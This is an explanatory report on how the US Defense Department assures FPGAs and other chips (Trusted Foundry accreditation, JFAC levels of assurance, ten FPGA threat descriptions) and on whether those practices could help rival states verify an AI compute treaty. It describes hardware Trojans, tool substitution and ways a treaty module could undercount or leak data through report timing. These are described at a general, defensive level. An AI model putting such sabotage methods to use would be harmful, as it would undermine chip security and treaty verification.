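# US defense assurance of FPGAs as a precedent for treaty verification hardware

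## FPGAs, the Defense Department's supply problem and the treaty question

A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip whose logic circuit the user sets after manufacture by loading data into it, whereas most chips have their circuits fixed at the factory. An FPGA contains a grid of small circuits and wires that can join them in many ways. The loaded data determines what each small circuit computes and which wires connect. The same part can be a radar filter in one product and a motor controller in another.

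The US Defense Department uses FPGAs heavily. Shanahan (2017), in *Field Programmable Gate Array (FPGA) Assurance*, a briefing from the department's hardware assurance office, listed radar, missile control, satellites, ships, drones and communications equipment among the applications. The department cannot make these chips itself, and most of them come from factories that it does not control. So it has had to work out how a buyer can come to trust a chip that somebody else made. (The department now also uses the name Department of War, which appears on the web page NSA's *DoD Microelectronics Guidance*, though most of the documents listed there still carry the older name.)

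Two rival states that agreed to limit artificial intelligence might face a harder version of the Defense Department's supply problem. Both would have to trust the chips in any device used to verify compliance, and neither would have much reason to trust the other's engineers.

### From source code to circuit

The basic unit of an FPGA is the lookup table, a tiny memory that stores the output of a logic function for each combination of inputs. A table with four inputs has sixteen possible combinations, so it stores sixteen bits. If the only 1 is stored for the combination in which all four inputs are on, the table behaves as an AND gate. Other patterns make it behave as other gates, and there are 2¹⁶, or 65,536, possible patterns in total. Programmable switches connect many thousands of these tables into a larger circuit, usually alongside fixed parts such as multipliers, memory blocks and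 sometimes whole processors.

Most FPGAs hold these settings in memory that goes blank when the power goes off, so a separate memory chip on the same circuit board reloads them at every startup. Neal Ziring, technical director of the Cybersecurity Directorate at the US National Security Agency (NSA), said in a Federal News Network interview, *The NSA has advice for protecting the smallest elements*, that FPGAs run at the speed of hardware but have nearly the flexibility of software. A military radio, for instance, can be updated to handle a new type of signal without a new chip.

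The alternative to an FPGA is an application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC), a chip whose function the manufacturer fixes permanently. ASICs are ten to a thousand times as fast, by Shanahan's figures, but the buyer must pay for a custom design and production run, which is hard to justify for a few hundred missiles.

ASICs and FPGAs also expose their buyers to different kinds of sabotage. An ASIC factory receives the complete layout of the finished circuit, so a saboteur there can study it and decide what to attack. An FPGA factory makes a general-purpose part and need not know that any particular unit will end up in a radar. According to NSA's *DoD Microelectronics* (2023), a guide to protecting the most critical FPGA-based systems, a saboteur who alters the design of a whole FPGA family can plant a weakness for later use but cannot single out one weapons program. However, the FPGA's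 owner must also protect the data that turns the blank chip into a circuit.

That data begins as a text description of the desired circuit, which an engineer writes in a hardware description language (HDL). HDL looks like programming code, and other engineers can read and criticize it. Software then translates the HDL into a netlist, a list of logic elements and the connections between them, in a step called synthesis. Next, in place and route, it assigns each element to a physical location on a particular model of FPGA and chooses the wires to connect them so that signals arrive on time. Finally, the software writes the configuration file, or bitstream, which someone loads into the chip or the memory beside it.

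Besides the circuit, this file contains settings for the chip itself, including whether its test pins work, how it responds to tampering and how it stores its keys. An attacker might only need to change one of these settings, not the circuit.

People can read the HDL, but nobody reads the configuration file in the same way, because it is a long string of bits in a format that the FPGA vendor usually keeps proprietary. The software that produces the file typically comes from the same vendor. An engineer who reviews the HDL line by line is therefore checking only the intended circuit. Whether the chip contains that circuit depends on the software, the loading step and the silicon.

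### Who makes FPGAs, and for whom

Every working FPGA contains two designs by two different organizations. *FPGA Trust/Assurance Study*, a Sandia National Laboratories briefing (Johnson 2020), distinguishes the vendor, which designs the chip and has it manufactured, from the system developer, which buys the unprogrammed chip and the vendor's software, designs the application and loads it. Developers seldom write the whole application themselves. They buy ready-made blocks of HDL for common functions, so the application also includes other companies' work.

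Johnson counted four major vendors based in the United States: Xilinx, Intel, Microchip and Lattice. AMD has since bought Xilinx (in 2022), and Intel has sold 51% of Altera, its FPGA business, to the investment firm Silver Lake and kept 49%, as Altera (2025) announced in September. The Abu Dhabi firm MGX invested alongside Silver Lake, according to Abu Dhabi Media Office's *MGX joins Silver Lake in 51 percent acquisition of Altera*.

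An FPGA from an American vendor may be made abroad. Lattice Semiconductor warns in its annual report, *Form 10-K* (2026), of possible problems at the foundries that fabricate its chips, the contractors that package and test them, and its distributors. According to the copy of its risk disclosures in Quiver Quantitative's *Risk Factors Dashboard*, Lattice buys its wafers, the silicon discs that carry the finished circuits, from foreign foundries and has operations and research sites in China, the Philippines, Malaysia and India. A Lattice part in an American weapon may therefore have passed through a foreign foundry, a packaging plant, a distributor's warehouse and a board assembler before anyone in the Defense Department's supply chain could inspect it.

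The NSA guide says that most FPGA factories are foreign owned and that the Defense Department cannot control them. The US share of world chip manufacturing has fallen from 37% in 1990 to 12%, according to the National Academies' *Strategies to Enable Assured Access to Semiconductors for the Department of Defense* (2024), and leading contract manufacturers have grown up in Taiwan and South Korea.

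The Defense Department buys too small a share of the world's chips to dictate terms to manufacturers. In the early days of integrated circuits it could have insisted on better terms, because it was a major buyer and paid premium prices for early access to the technology that shrank and hardened the electronics of the Minuteman II missile. The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a research organization that works for the Pentagon, estimated that by 2017 defense accounted for just under 1% of world semiconductor output. An older Defense Department budget document put the share below 0.1%. The two figures differ by a factor of ten and may not count the same things.

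In its annual report, Lattice divides its customers into three markets and lists "Aerospace & Defense" as an industrial use, alongside humanoid robots and medical devices, rather than as a market of its own. Shanahan conceded in a briefing that the Defense Department had limited influence and that industry was unlikely to invest in checking its FPGAs and design tools unless somebody encouraged it. The department requires accredited suppliers for custom military chips (ASICs), but not for FPGAs.

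The main threat in the assurance guides is the hardware Trojan, a malicious change to a chip or circuit design that stays hidden until it takes effect. A typical Trojan has a trigger, such as a certain input or date, and a payload, which might disable the chip, corrupt its results or leak its secrets. The NSA guide's examples include an extra piece of silicon inside the chip's package that eavesdrops on it, a kill switch in the same place, and a flaw that makes devices fail at a preset time. Ordinary testing is poor at finding Trojans. If the trigger is one particular 64-bit value, a tester who tries a billion random values a second will need about 585 years, on average, to hit it. When the interviewer asked Ziring whether anyone had compromised FPGAs, he declined to discuss particular cases and pointed to counterfeit parts as the known problem across the industry. The guides claim only that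 a capable state could insert a Trojan, not that one has, but that possibility may be enough to concern a buyer planning decades ahead.

### A device that two rivals must believe

Suppose that two states agree to cap the amount of computing that goes into training any one AI model. Each wants to know what is happening in the other's data centers, and neither wants to let foreign inspectors wander among its servers. One answer is a treaty module, a device that sits at the monitored site, perhaps on the network cables, takes measurements and reports a result. The host state is the one whose site the module monitors, and the inspecting state is the one that must believe the readings. (Some proposals for AI treaties try to do without any such jointly trusted device.)

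A treaty module can fail by giving the inspecting state false readings or by leaking the host state's secrets. A Trojan in the module might, for example, stop counting for an hour when it detects a certain pattern in the traffic. A module that sees a data center's traffic is also well suited to spying, and a Trojan could hide what it learned in small variations in the timing of otherwise normal reports. The host is most concerned about leaks, though it also fears false readings that could make it look like it is cheating, while the inspecting state mainly fears that the module will miss activity.

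Each state therefore needs its own grounds for trust, and what reassures one will often alarm the other. If the host builds the module, it can be fairly sure that the module does not spy on it, but the inspecting state has good reason to doubt the numbers. If the inspecting state builds it, the host has good reason to fear spying. Buying the chips from a factory in a third country does not remove these worries, since each state may suspect the other of compromising the factory. Inspection raises the same problem. The host would like to examine the module at length before switching it on, which gives it time to tamper. The inspecting state would like to take the module home afterwards and dismantle it, which gives it a chance to take any data stored on it.

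The Defense Department has a much easier task in one respect, because it buys the chip, uses it and judges whether it is good enough, so it has only itself to convince. If its experts decide that the remaining risk is tolerable, it does not have to justify that decision to the factory in Taiwan. Under a treaty, the other side must also be convinced. An assurance practice could therefore work very well for the department and still be worthless as a model for a treaty module, because a rival could not take part in it or would have no reason to believe the result.

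### Three grounds for trust

Whether a rival could believe the result depends mostly on what the practice rests on, and there are three possibilities.

A practice may depend on the loyalty of vetted people and sites. The NSA guide tells programs to assign much of the design and checking work to staff who hold at least a Secret clearance, meaning that the US government has vetted them for access to classified information. This is sensible for an American program, but a rival state would see the clearance as a sign of loyalty to the United States and would be very unlikely to trust an inspection team made up entirely of people who hold one. The rival could hardly solve this by adding its own engineers to the team, because they would be very unlikely to obtain the clearance.

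Some practices depend on information that one state withholds. The Joint Federated Assurance Center (JFAC), a federation of US defense organizations for hardware and software assurance, evaluates families of FPGAs for built-in weaknesses and shares its findings with American programs at several levels of classification. A program manager with the right clearance can read the findings and act on them. A foreign government would at best learn the conclusions without the reasons for them. It might also wonder whether the United States had found a weakness in the chip and kept it secret for its own use, and no US assurance would resolve that doubt.

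That leaves evidence that either side can reproduce. The simplest example is the reproducible build, in which a second team repeats every step from HDL to configuration file and compares its file with the first team's. The NSA guide calls for both teams to use the same HDL, software version and settings, and for the second team to obtain and install its copy of the software independently. The two files should then be identical, apart from details such as timestamps. If they differ in any other way, someone has to find the cause, which is possibly a doctored copy of the software. Neither team needs to trust the other, so an engineer in Beijing and an engineer in Maryland could each run the build in their own country and compare the results bit by bit.

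Real practices tend to mix these grounds. The NSA guide recommends the rebuild as a defense against an adversary who replaces the design software with a modified copy, or who inserts a compromised design into the application after the program has verified it. It also requires cleared staff and a secured computing environment, and a program can use a classified network for the latter. A treaty would have to do without those requirements, but much of the rebuild's value would remain because comparing the files gives the same result whoever does it. A rival state may even be a better second builder than an American contractor. The guide requires independence because an attacker might know how a program obtains and installs its tools, and few teams would be more independent of each other than those of two hostile governments.

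Reproducible evidence still shows only what the procedure tests. If the vendor's official software contained a Trojan before anyone bought it, both governments would produce the same compromised file, and the match would falsely reassure them. Rebuilding the file requires a computer and a software license, but examining the silicon requires a laboratory that can take a modern chip apart layer by layer. If only one of the two states has such a laboratory, the other would have to trust its rival's findings.

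## Trusted Foundry accreditation and why FPGAs fall outside it

The Defense Department's longest-running program for trusting chips depends almost entirely on vetted people. Since the early 2000s, the department has kept a list of design houses, factories and packaging plants that work under US security clearances, and it must buy custom military chips from them where it can. Ordinary FPGAs fall outside this rule, so the department has had to find other ways to trust them.

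### From IBM to GlobalFoundries

The department and NSA founded the Trusted Foundry Program in 2003, according to *Building Mission Assurance with Trusted Suppliers* (2023), a National Defense Industrial Association (NDIA) conference presentation. In her 2015 testimony to a House subcommittee, *Trusted Defense Microelectronics*, Marie Mak put the start in 2004. Mak was a director at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress.

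At first the program was essentially a contract with IBM, the only US-based company that could make the advanced chips the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies wanted. An NSA unit called the Trusted Access Program Office managed the contract, and agencies across the government could order through it. In 2006 the Pentagon opened the program to firms with older technologies. The Defense Microelectronics Activity (DMEA), the Pentagon's specialist chip agency, finalized the criteria for accrediting them. By August 2014 there were 64 trusted suppliers, but industry officials told GAO that contractors made little use of any except IBM because the others lacked the technologies the contractors needed.

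Mak's main criticism was that the department had tried to keep malicious content out of its chips and to keep secrets from leaking, but had no plan for losing its one advanced supplier. The Defense Science Board, a panel of outside advisers, had called for urgent action on chip supply in 2005. In October 2014, IBM announced plans to transfer its chip factories to GlobalFoundries, a foreign-owned company based in the United States, and the transfer was complete by July 2015. In October 2015, Mak told Congress that the department had no near-term alternative to those factories.

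So the department kept using the factories and accepted their new owner. In September 2023 it gave GlobalFoundries a fixed-price contract worth up to $3.13 billion, with a ten-year ordering period. The first award was $17.3 million (GlobalFoundries, 2023). Janes counted the contract as the third such agreement, after two of ten years each, a count that must include the years when IBM owned the factories. The Trusted Access Program Office, now part of the Defense Microelectronics Activity, has yearly options to continue the contract through 2033.

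DMEA also accredited the company's factory in Malta, New York, in 2023 for chips made with a 12-nanometer process, according to Electronics360's *GlobalFoundries becomes DoD trusted supplier* (2023). Smaller numbers generally mean more advanced chips, and the largest commercial foundries were already making chips well below 12 nanometers. In GlobalFoundries' announcement, DMEA director Nicholas Martin called this the most advanced ASIC technology available from any accredited supplier. Eight years after Mak's testimony, the department still got its most advanced accredited process from one company.

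### How a supplier earns accreditation

DMEA accredits a supplier for particular services at a particular site. The applicant is usually a company, but universities and government laboratories also apply. In 2017 the accredited suppliers included an NSA microelectronics group and DMEA itself.

The accredited services cover chip production from design to testing. Design houses draw up the circuit, and aggregators combine several customers' designs on one wafer to share the cost. Mask makers produce the patterned plates used to project the design onto silicon, and foundries make the wafers. Other firms do further processing on the finished wafers, package the chips or test them. Customers can hire an accredited broker to arrange the whole chain instead of dealing with each firm separately. NDIA's 2023 presentation counted 83 suppliers offering 193 accredited services as of 6 September that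 year, compared with 78 suppliers in October 2016. DMEA posts the current list on its website.

An applicant needs security clearances for its premises and people. DMEA asks another Pentagon agency, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, to grant them. According to NDIA's *Building Mission Assurance with Trusted Suppliers* (2024), the following year's version of the presentation, the applicant also needs a written plan for tracking materials, systems for controlling quality and changes to designs, production process controls, and a program of internal and external audits. DMEA reviews each accreditation annually.

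Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia receives DoD 'trusted foundry' accreditation* describes Category 1A as the grade with the strictest protection. This accreditation allowed Sandia's factory to make both classified and unclassified chips. By contrast, one broker in 2016 held Category 1B accreditation for a process it could offer only for unclassified work. The Defense Microelectronics Activity's *Accreditation of Trust* (2018) is a Category 1A certificate for a BAE Systems site, valid for two years before renewal. It covered design, aggregation, brokerage, packaging and testing, but not fabrication, so a customer of that site would have needed another accredited supplier to make the wafers.

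The chips travel between suppliers under a chain of custody, a continuous record of who held them and what happened to them. NDIA's 2023 presentation describes documents covering acquisition, transfer, handling and disposal; logs of materials and staff; and "line-of-sight monitoring". For example, when a batch of wafers leaves a foundry for a packaging plant, the record should show who released it and who received it. If there is a gap in the record, somebody could have swapped or altered the wafers.

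Many accredited suppliers also run an ordinary commercial line, and a buyer has to ask explicitly for the trusted one. Two chips from the same factory can therefore differ in status, depending on who handled them and under what controls. DMEA inspects the people and the process, and a chip counts as trusted because cleared staff made it under those controls, whether or not anyone has taken one apart to check it.

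### Which chips the rule covers

The requirement to use these suppliers comes from Department of Defense Instruction 5200.44, *Protection of Mission Critical Functions to Achieve Trusted Systems and Networks* (current version 2024). It applies to "custom designed, custom manufactured" integrated circuits and related services for what the instruction calls applicable systems, and to "such products and services tailored for a specific DoD military end use". Applicable systems include national security systems and others whose failure or compromise would do serious damage, such as nuclear command and missile defense. If no trusted supplier is available, the head of the military service or agency concerned can approve another source after considering the risks.

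An off-the-shelf FPGA does not meet this description, because its vendor designed it for the general market. Earlier versions of the instruction made this clearer by stating that the rule covered chips "generally referred to as" ASICs. The Defense Microelectronics Activity's *Trusted Supplier Program* web page still quotes that wording, but the current instruction mentions neither ASICs nor FPGAs.

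Loading a radar circuit into a stock FPGA probably does not bring the chip under the rule. The word "tailored" could be read to cover that work, but "such products" most naturally means the custom chips in the first half of the sentence, and the contractor has customized only the configuration file. It is less clear from the instruction whether designing that file counts as a custom "service".

Some FPGA companies have nevertheless joined the program. In 2017 the San Jose site of Microsemi, an FPGA vendor now part of Microchip, was accredited for design, brokerage and testing, but not for fabrication. A customer could therefore get help from an accredited design team without getting chips from an accredited factory.

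FPGAs fall outside the supplier rule, but the rest of the instruction still applies to them. The Department of Defense's definition of a "critical component" includes both commercial and custom hardware that supports or could endanger an essential function. A program that puts an FPGA in a missile's guidance system must therefore assess the vendor, look for vulnerabilities and reduce the risk to a level that suits the system's importance. The instruction points programs to JFAC's laboratories and tools for help. An older version listed FPGAs among the components whose supply chains needed protection when the supplier could tell that the parts were going to the Defense Department.

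Extending the supplier rule to FPGAs would be difficult in any case. The department buys too few of them to make vendors move production into accredited factories, and in 2023 no accredited factory could have made a vendor's newest chips if they needed a process more advanced than 12 nanometers. A program can instead have an accredited factory make a custom chip with a block of programmable logic built in, but then it must pay for a custom chip.

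### From trusted factories to measured assurance

After the IBM sale, the Department of Defense began looking for ways to use factories it did not control. *Optimizing the Air Force Acquisition Strategy of Secure and Reliable Electronic Components* (2016), a National Academies workshop report, said that there were no current alternatives to the trusted foundry model. The Defense Science Board then concluded that a factory owned by the department would cost too much. It recommended using advanced commercial foundries under a long-term strategy that did "not rely exclusively on trust", and researching new tools against supply-chain attacks. In its budget request for fiscal 2018, the department moved $84.2 million from the Trusted Foundry budget line to verification work and a project called "New Trust Approach Development".

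That approach became official policy in June 2025 with the Department of Defense's *Assured Access to Trusted Microelectronics* (2025), also known as Instruction 5200.50. It lets the military services and agencies use accredited suppliers, "evidence-based assurance", or another risk-based method that the head of the organization approves. Evidence-based assurance means using data to make a reasoned case that the risks are under control. The case can draw on test results, a chip's security features, steps against counterfeits and the use of an accredited supplier, so accreditation has become one kind of evidence among several. Custom chips must still come from accredited suppliers when these are available.

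NSA took a similar position in its first guidance on assuring ASICs, published in August 2026. According to Rambus, which sells chip security technology, the guidance keeps the accredited-supplier requirement unless a program obtains a waiver, and calls for extra checks whenever any of the work takes place outside the accredited chain. This could affect many projects, since even an accredited design house may use other companies' design software and ready-made circuit blocks. The accompanying catalog sorts threats to ASICs into 18 categories, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA releases guidance to address threats in ASIC development*.

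The strongest argument for measured assurance is access to the most advanced commercial chips, which a department must do without if it buys only from accredited factories. Measurement can also catch problems that vetting misses. A cleared engineer can be bribed to add something to a layout, and a clean audit would reveal little about the change. A good physical examination might find it regardless of who made it.

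Supporters of accreditation answer that it stops tampering before it happens. A test looks for tampering afterwards and can easily miss a well-made Trojan, as the arithmetic of hidden triggers shows. Accreditation also protects secrets. Sending a classified design to a commercial factory reveals it to the factory's staff, and no later test of the chips can undo that. NDIA's 2023 presentation called trusted suppliers the current standard for confidentiality, although its panel came largely from accredited suppliers. In a 2024 announcement by SkyWater, a chipmaker with an accredited factory, DMEA's director still described accreditation as "a cornerstone in semiconductor assurance".

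SLDinfo's *DoD, NSA and Dependency on Foreign Microelectronics* (2016) reported that the House Armed Services Committee also wanted to better understand what trust capabilities the commercial market already had. The department was considering at the time how to buy from factories outside the program.

Keeping the design secret from the factory matters much less for a treaty module than for a weapon, because both states should know the module's design. That removes one of the best reasons to prefer an accredited factory. The remaining concern is tampering, and a rival would much rather check for it with measurements than rely on an American certificate.

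### What a rival would make of accreditation

In the BAE certificate, DMEA expresses confidence in the supplier's ability to deliver to "end users within the United States Government". If China were considering a treaty module from the same supplier, it would see from the certificate that American officials had vetted the staff and controlled the premises. This would make the supplier look more dangerous to China, since US intelligence would probably find it easier to arrange a hidden change there than in an ordinary commercial factory.

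China could not easily resolve the doubt by examining the chips. DMEA's program page lists protection against unauthorized reverse engineering and "evaluation of their possible vulnerabilities" among the duties of a trusted source. That protection is sensible for a missile component that an enemy might capture, but a treaty partner would need to do this kind of evaluation. The United States could authorize it for a particular module, but that would set aside one of the program's main protections.

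The best evidence that the program can accommodate foreigners is that a foreign government owned its most important foundry, GlobalFoundries. When GlobalFoundries took over IBM's factories, it belonged to Mubadala, an investment company owned by the government of Abu Dhabi. By 2017 the former IBM factories in Vermont and New York were accredited under a GlobalFoundries subsidiary.

Mak testified publicly that the sale cleared US regulatory review but did not describe the conditions. The general rules for foreign-owned contractors give a good idea of what such conditions look like. A foreign-owned company can get a facility clearance only after it limits the owner's influence over its classified work. Under a special security agreement, the owner is represented on the board, but cleared US citizens from outside the company also sit on the board and oversee security. A proxy agreement is stricter: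 cleared US citizens exercise the owner's voting rights, and the owner has almost no part in running the business.

A rival state would want to watch production and examine the results, and would have little interest in owning shares in the factory. Abu Dhabi's ownership gave it no right to watch production or examine the results on the accredited line, even though it is a US security partner. The program has also accredited sites abroad, including an IBM packaging plant in Quebec and a foundry in Sydney, both of which held accreditation in 2017. Canada and Australia are close allies, and Instruction 5200.50 calls for a policy on how allies and partners can take part in the department's chip supply. These cases show that the United States will extend trust to friendly countries that accept its rules, but none involves two governments that distrust each other both supervising the same factory.

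Chain-of-custody records look more useful to a rival, because a rival can check a log of who held a batch of wafers, and when, without trusting the person who wrote it. Opening the existing records would be hard because they could connect named staff and production dates to particular weapons, and because Instruction 5200.50 requires the department to safeguard export-controlled and proprietary information as well as classified information. A separate production run for treaty modules would avoid exposing most of the military secrets, though the factory would still want to hide the details of its manufacturing process.

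The second state would also need a reason to believe the log, since an employee who swapped a wafer could write a false entry to hide the swap. It could extend the line-of-sight monitoring by posting its own observer next to the American one, keeping a separate log and comparing the two afterwards. This would work quite well for a sealed box going from a foundry to a packaging plant, but less well inside the foundry, where a wafer goes through hundreds of steps and spends much of its time in closed machines. Even two perfect logs could not show that the masks were free of Trojans when production began.

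Off-the-shelf FPGAs come with no such record from the trusted program. The two states could start a joint log when they bought the chips, but it would not cover what happened to the chips before the sale.

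## The Joint Federated Assurance Center and its three levels of assurance

A program that buys an off-the-shelf FPGA has to do its own checking. The Joint Federated Assurance Center (JFAC) exists partly to help programs do this. Its laboratories worked on NSA's guides to what to check and what sort of attacker to expect. The three levels of assurance (LoA1, LoA2 and LoA3) are for systems of increasing importance.

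### A federation that Congress ordered

In December 2013, Congress told the Defense Department to create a joint federation for securing its hardware and software. The department was to consider whether existing centers could do the work and to devise a strategy for finding the resources to fill any gaps, according to a conference presentation from NDIA (2017). Congress allowed 180 days for a charter, but the department took more than a year. The Deputy Secretary of Defense ordered the charter into effect on 9 February 2015, in the cover memorandum to the Department of Defense's *Joint Federated Assurance Center (JFAC) Charter* (2015). The federation, known as JFAC, serves weapons, information systems and national security systems, according to Nowotny's *Joint Federated Assurance Center* (2023), a briefing by its director.

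Congress replaced the 2013 provision in December 2024 with a section of the US Code. The official text on GovInfo, the government's publishing service, places JFAC in the office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering, under a steering group. PolicyRisk's *§4129 Joint Federated Assurance Center*, a copy of the current law, lists JFAC's duties, which include standardizing test methods, coordinating purchases of assurance tools and modeling threats to the chip supply chain. None of the duties involves a foreign government, and the law's stated purpose is to serve the Defense Department's needs. American officials would probably need new authority to use JFAC's laboratories for a treaty.

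Four laboratories worked on the LoA3 guide: the NSA's, the Air Force Research Laboratory, the Navy's warfare center at Crane and the Army's aviation and missile center. According to *JFAC Workshop*, a GOMACTech conference announcement, JFAC's laboratories look for and analyze vulnerabilities, advise on countermeasures and share information about new threats.

A program can follow the guides without involving JFAC, except where a step requires it, but NSA recommends consulting JFAC early. A program that is unsure which level a component needs can ask JFAC before the preliminary design review, which examines the basic design. JFAC should evaluate the program's risk analysis and its plan for reducing the risks before the critical design review, which examines the detailed design. JFAC can also investigate problems later. At LoA3, a program will probably have to work directly with a JFAC laboratory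 or other specialists.

A rival state can read much of this because NSA publishes the guides on its website. But it cannot log in to JFAC's portal, which requires a Defense Department identity card, and programs have to ask JFAC for some supporting documents.

### How a program finds its level

NSA uses "hardware assurance" to mean confidence, supported by evidence, that an adversary has not given a chip or its configuration some unexpected feature or behavior. *Field Programmable Gate Array Levels of Assurance and Best Practices Overview* (Johnson 2023), a briefing by the technical director of JFAC's FPGA work, describes the three levels as acceptable, medium and high confidence. These are grades, not measured probabilities. JFAC's specialists thought they already knew enough to write a first set of practices, so they did not wait for more research.

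To choose a level of assurance (LoA), a program first considers how badly the United States would suffer if the whole system failed or an enemy took control of it. At LoA1, the loss would meaningfully reduce American capability, but the department's essential operations would continue. At LoA2, the consequences would be grave and essential operations might suffer, but backups would be available and the failure would not spread across many other systems. At LoA3, the failure would interrupt essential operations, might spread widely and could threaten the existence of the US government. The senior official who approves the program's major stages makes the final decision on the level.

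The program then rates each component. NSA uses the example of an airplane that needs LoA3. Every critical component starts at LoA3, and analysts work out how its failure would affect the airplane. The component stays at LoA3 if the result would be total mission failure or unacceptable degradation, drops to LoA2 if the loss would be partial and acceptable, and drops to LoA1 if the loss would be negligible. According to a reader's comment on Bruce Schneier's blog post *Levels of Assurance for DoD Microelectronics* (2022), in NSA's diagram the encrypted communications stay at LoA3, the flight controls drop to LoA2 and the ground speed sensor drops to LoA1.

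The reader found these ratings a bit surprising, with some reason. Under NSA's table, an LoA2 rating for flight controls means that losing them would cause the airplane only an acceptable, partial loss. The ratings may not matter much, since the airplane is fictional.

A program should also not give a networked component a lower level than any other component that trusts it or has an unfiltered connection to it. Suppose the flight controls adjust automatically to readings from the ground speed sensor. An attacker who controls the sensor can then influence the flight controls, so the sensor needs LoA2 as well. The same reasoning would apply inside a treaty module. If its FPGA relies on a cheap clock chip to time a training run, the clock should have as much protection as the FPGA.

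Choosing a level for a treaty module as a whole is harder, because NSA's scale measures only harm to the United States. A false reading might seem tolerable to one state and disastrous to the other, depending on what each believes its rival could do with an undetected training run. The simplest solution is for each state to rate the module separately and both to apply the higher rating.

### What each level assumes about the attacker

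NSA describes an attack by five attributes. Access is the opening the attacker needs, such as a network, a building or a person. Technology is the difficulty of the tools, and investment is the money, labor and time the attack takes. Value of effect is what the attacker gains if the attack works, and targetability is how well the attacker can choose the victim and the moment. Each level of assurance includes everything in the levels below it, and the table shows what each one adds.

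| Attribute | LoA1 | LoA2 adds | LoA3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | One easy opening, such as an internet-connected network | One difficult opening, such as an isolated network or a cleared person, or several easy ones | Several difficult openings in different parts of the supply chain |
| Technology | Public tools and research, or simple advances on them | Techniques that are not publicly available but carry little risk of failure | Techniques that research suggests a known adversary could develop |
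| Investment | Up to six person-years of expert work | Up to about 50 person-years across many specialties | A national program involving many organizations |
| Value of effect | Disables the system or takes control of it | Plants a weakness for later use | Degrades performance with no precise planned effect |
| Targetability | The attacker controls the target and the timing | The attack reaches only some systems, and the attacker cannot choose which | The attacker strikes blindly and has little control over the result |

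The first three attributes measure the resources an attack requires, and the last two measure its usefulness to the attacker. LoA1 therefore covers attacks that require few resources and are very useful, which NSA considers the most likely. A program at LoA3 must also consider attacks that require enormous resources, are of little use, or both. One attack of little use is a flaw that makes every chip in a family fail on a preset date, whoever owns it. If an attack both requires enormous resources and is of little use, a LoA3 program can do its own analysis and may decide that the attack does not matter to its system.

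Six person-years is little work for a government, since three engineers could do it in two years. If a program relies on the effort an attack requires to protect an LoA1 system, its countermeasure must raise that effort above six person-years and force the attacker to recruit specialists from other fields. NSA does not accept scrambling the design data for this purpose, because attackers have historically learned to undo it fairly quickly.

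The definition of access would need the most rewriting for a treaty. NSA's list of single, easy openings includes one uncleared American, and also any number of foreign nationals from a "high threat country" who have access to part of the supply chain. A hundred Chinese engineers would therefore count as one easy opening, which makes sense for an American program because Beijing could give them all the same instructions. A Chinese program would have equally good reason to count any number of cleared Americans as one easy opening. A treaty could adopt both views by treating everyone who answers to one government as a single point of access. An attack would then count as difficult only if it required people from both sides.

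### The ten threats

Johnson explained that JFAC sorted attacks on FPGAs into ten threat descriptions (TDs), grouping those that share characteristics or countermeasures. The starting levels below come from NSA's LoA1 and LoA2 guides.

| Threat | What the attacker does | Begins at |
|---|---|---|
| TD 1 | Exploits a known vulnerability in the FPGA or its design software | LoA1 |
| TD 2 | Inserts a malicious counterfeit chip | LoA1 |
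| TD 3 | Compromises the process of designing the application | LoA1 |
| TD 4 | Interferes with assembly or with the loading of keys and data | LoA1 |
| TD 5 | Compromises a ready-made block of HDL from another company | LoA1 |
| TD 6 | Swaps the configuration file in the system | LoA1 |
| TD 7 | Replaces the vendor's design software with a modified copy | LoA1 |
| TD 8 | Alters the design of a whole FPGA family | LoA2 |
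| TD 9 | Compromises a single-board computer that uses the FPGA | LoA1 |
| TD 10 | Alters the vendor's design software while the vendor is developing it | LoA2 |

TD 7 and TD 10 both lead to compromised design software, but in TD 7 the vendor's original is sound, so a defense program can detect the substitution by comparing its copy with the original. That check fails in TD 10, because the original is itself compromised. It also fails in TD 8, where the vendor sells the altered chip as the genuine product. TD 8 and TD 10 would be the most serious of these threats for a treaty, since both states would probably be relying on the same vendor.

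Although TD 8 is not a threat at LoA1, JFAC requires LoA1 programs to answer questions about the FPGAs they use. The LoA1 guide includes TD 10 only in an appendix on programmable logic blocks inside custom chips.

LoA3 broadens some of the existing threats but adds no new ones. At LoA1 and LoA2, the "known vulnerability" in TD 1 is a published one, so a program can search public databases for it. At LoA3, NSA also counts vulnerabilities that only the adversary or the vendor knows about. A program can hardly look those up, though NSA suggests asking the vendor's engineers for unreleased reports.

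### When the attacker holds a clearance

At LoA1, the attacker has no help from cleared insiders. Starting at LoA2, NSA assumes that one cleared insider is working for the enemy, and it concludes that cleared staff and classified buildings are no longer enough on their own. Many of its countermeasures therefore use two teams that work independently. At LoA3, NSA assumes one or more such insiders, possibly in different parts of the supply chain. A good countermeasure at that level forces the attacker to recruit and coordinate several cleared people in different places, which makes discovery more likely.

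NSA still encourages programs to use cleared staff as much as possible. But in a footnote to the 2022 definitions, it conceded that the US government had no specific way of assessing whether a person was likely to take part in sabotage. NSA wrote that until the government has one, redundancy is "an equally valid method". This concession is useful for a treaty because a rival could take part in the redundancy.

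Most of the benefit of using two teams comes from their independence. Suppose, as a rough example, that each team has a one in twenty chance of containing a saboteur who can falsify its result. If the teams are independent, the chance that both results are false is one in four hundred. If the same foreign service recruits from both teams, or both use the same doctored software, the chance could be close to one in twenty.

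An American program has to work to create that independence, but two rival states would have much more of it from the start. A false result could get past both teams only if the inspecting state helped the host deceive it. LoA2 and LoA3 are therefore the closest match in American practice to a treaty between rivals. NSA designed their procedures to give a believable result even when someone with full access is an enemy, and each treaty state would assume that of the other's staff.

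In NSA's model, most of the staff are loyal and a saboteur has to hide from colleagues, but under a treaty the host's whole team might be following the same secret order. Splitting the American staff into two teams might reassure an American program manager, but it would not reassure China, so each state in a treaty would have to supply its own team.

NSA's treatment of suppliers would also suit a treaty. A program cannot accept a vendor's statement that it has dealt with a threat and must verify the work itself, because an attacker may get in through the vendor. An inspecting state would regard the host's statements in the same way, but it might lack the means to verify them. NSA expects LoA1 to be achievable with purely commercial technology, but LoA2 and LoA3 may require tools that belong to the US government. The levels whose assumptions about insiders best suit a treaty may therefore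 also be the hardest for a rival to carry out itself.

### What the guides leave out

The assurance guides cover an FPGA from manufacture until someone first attaches it to a circuit board. After that, NSA leaves each program to define its own protection as the board becomes part of a larger system. Some of the earlier precautions still work, since a properly configured FPGA checks its configuration file each time it loads. But a treaty module might spend years in a building that the host controls, where a technician could open the case at night. This may be the most dangerous period for the module, and the guides offer little help with it.

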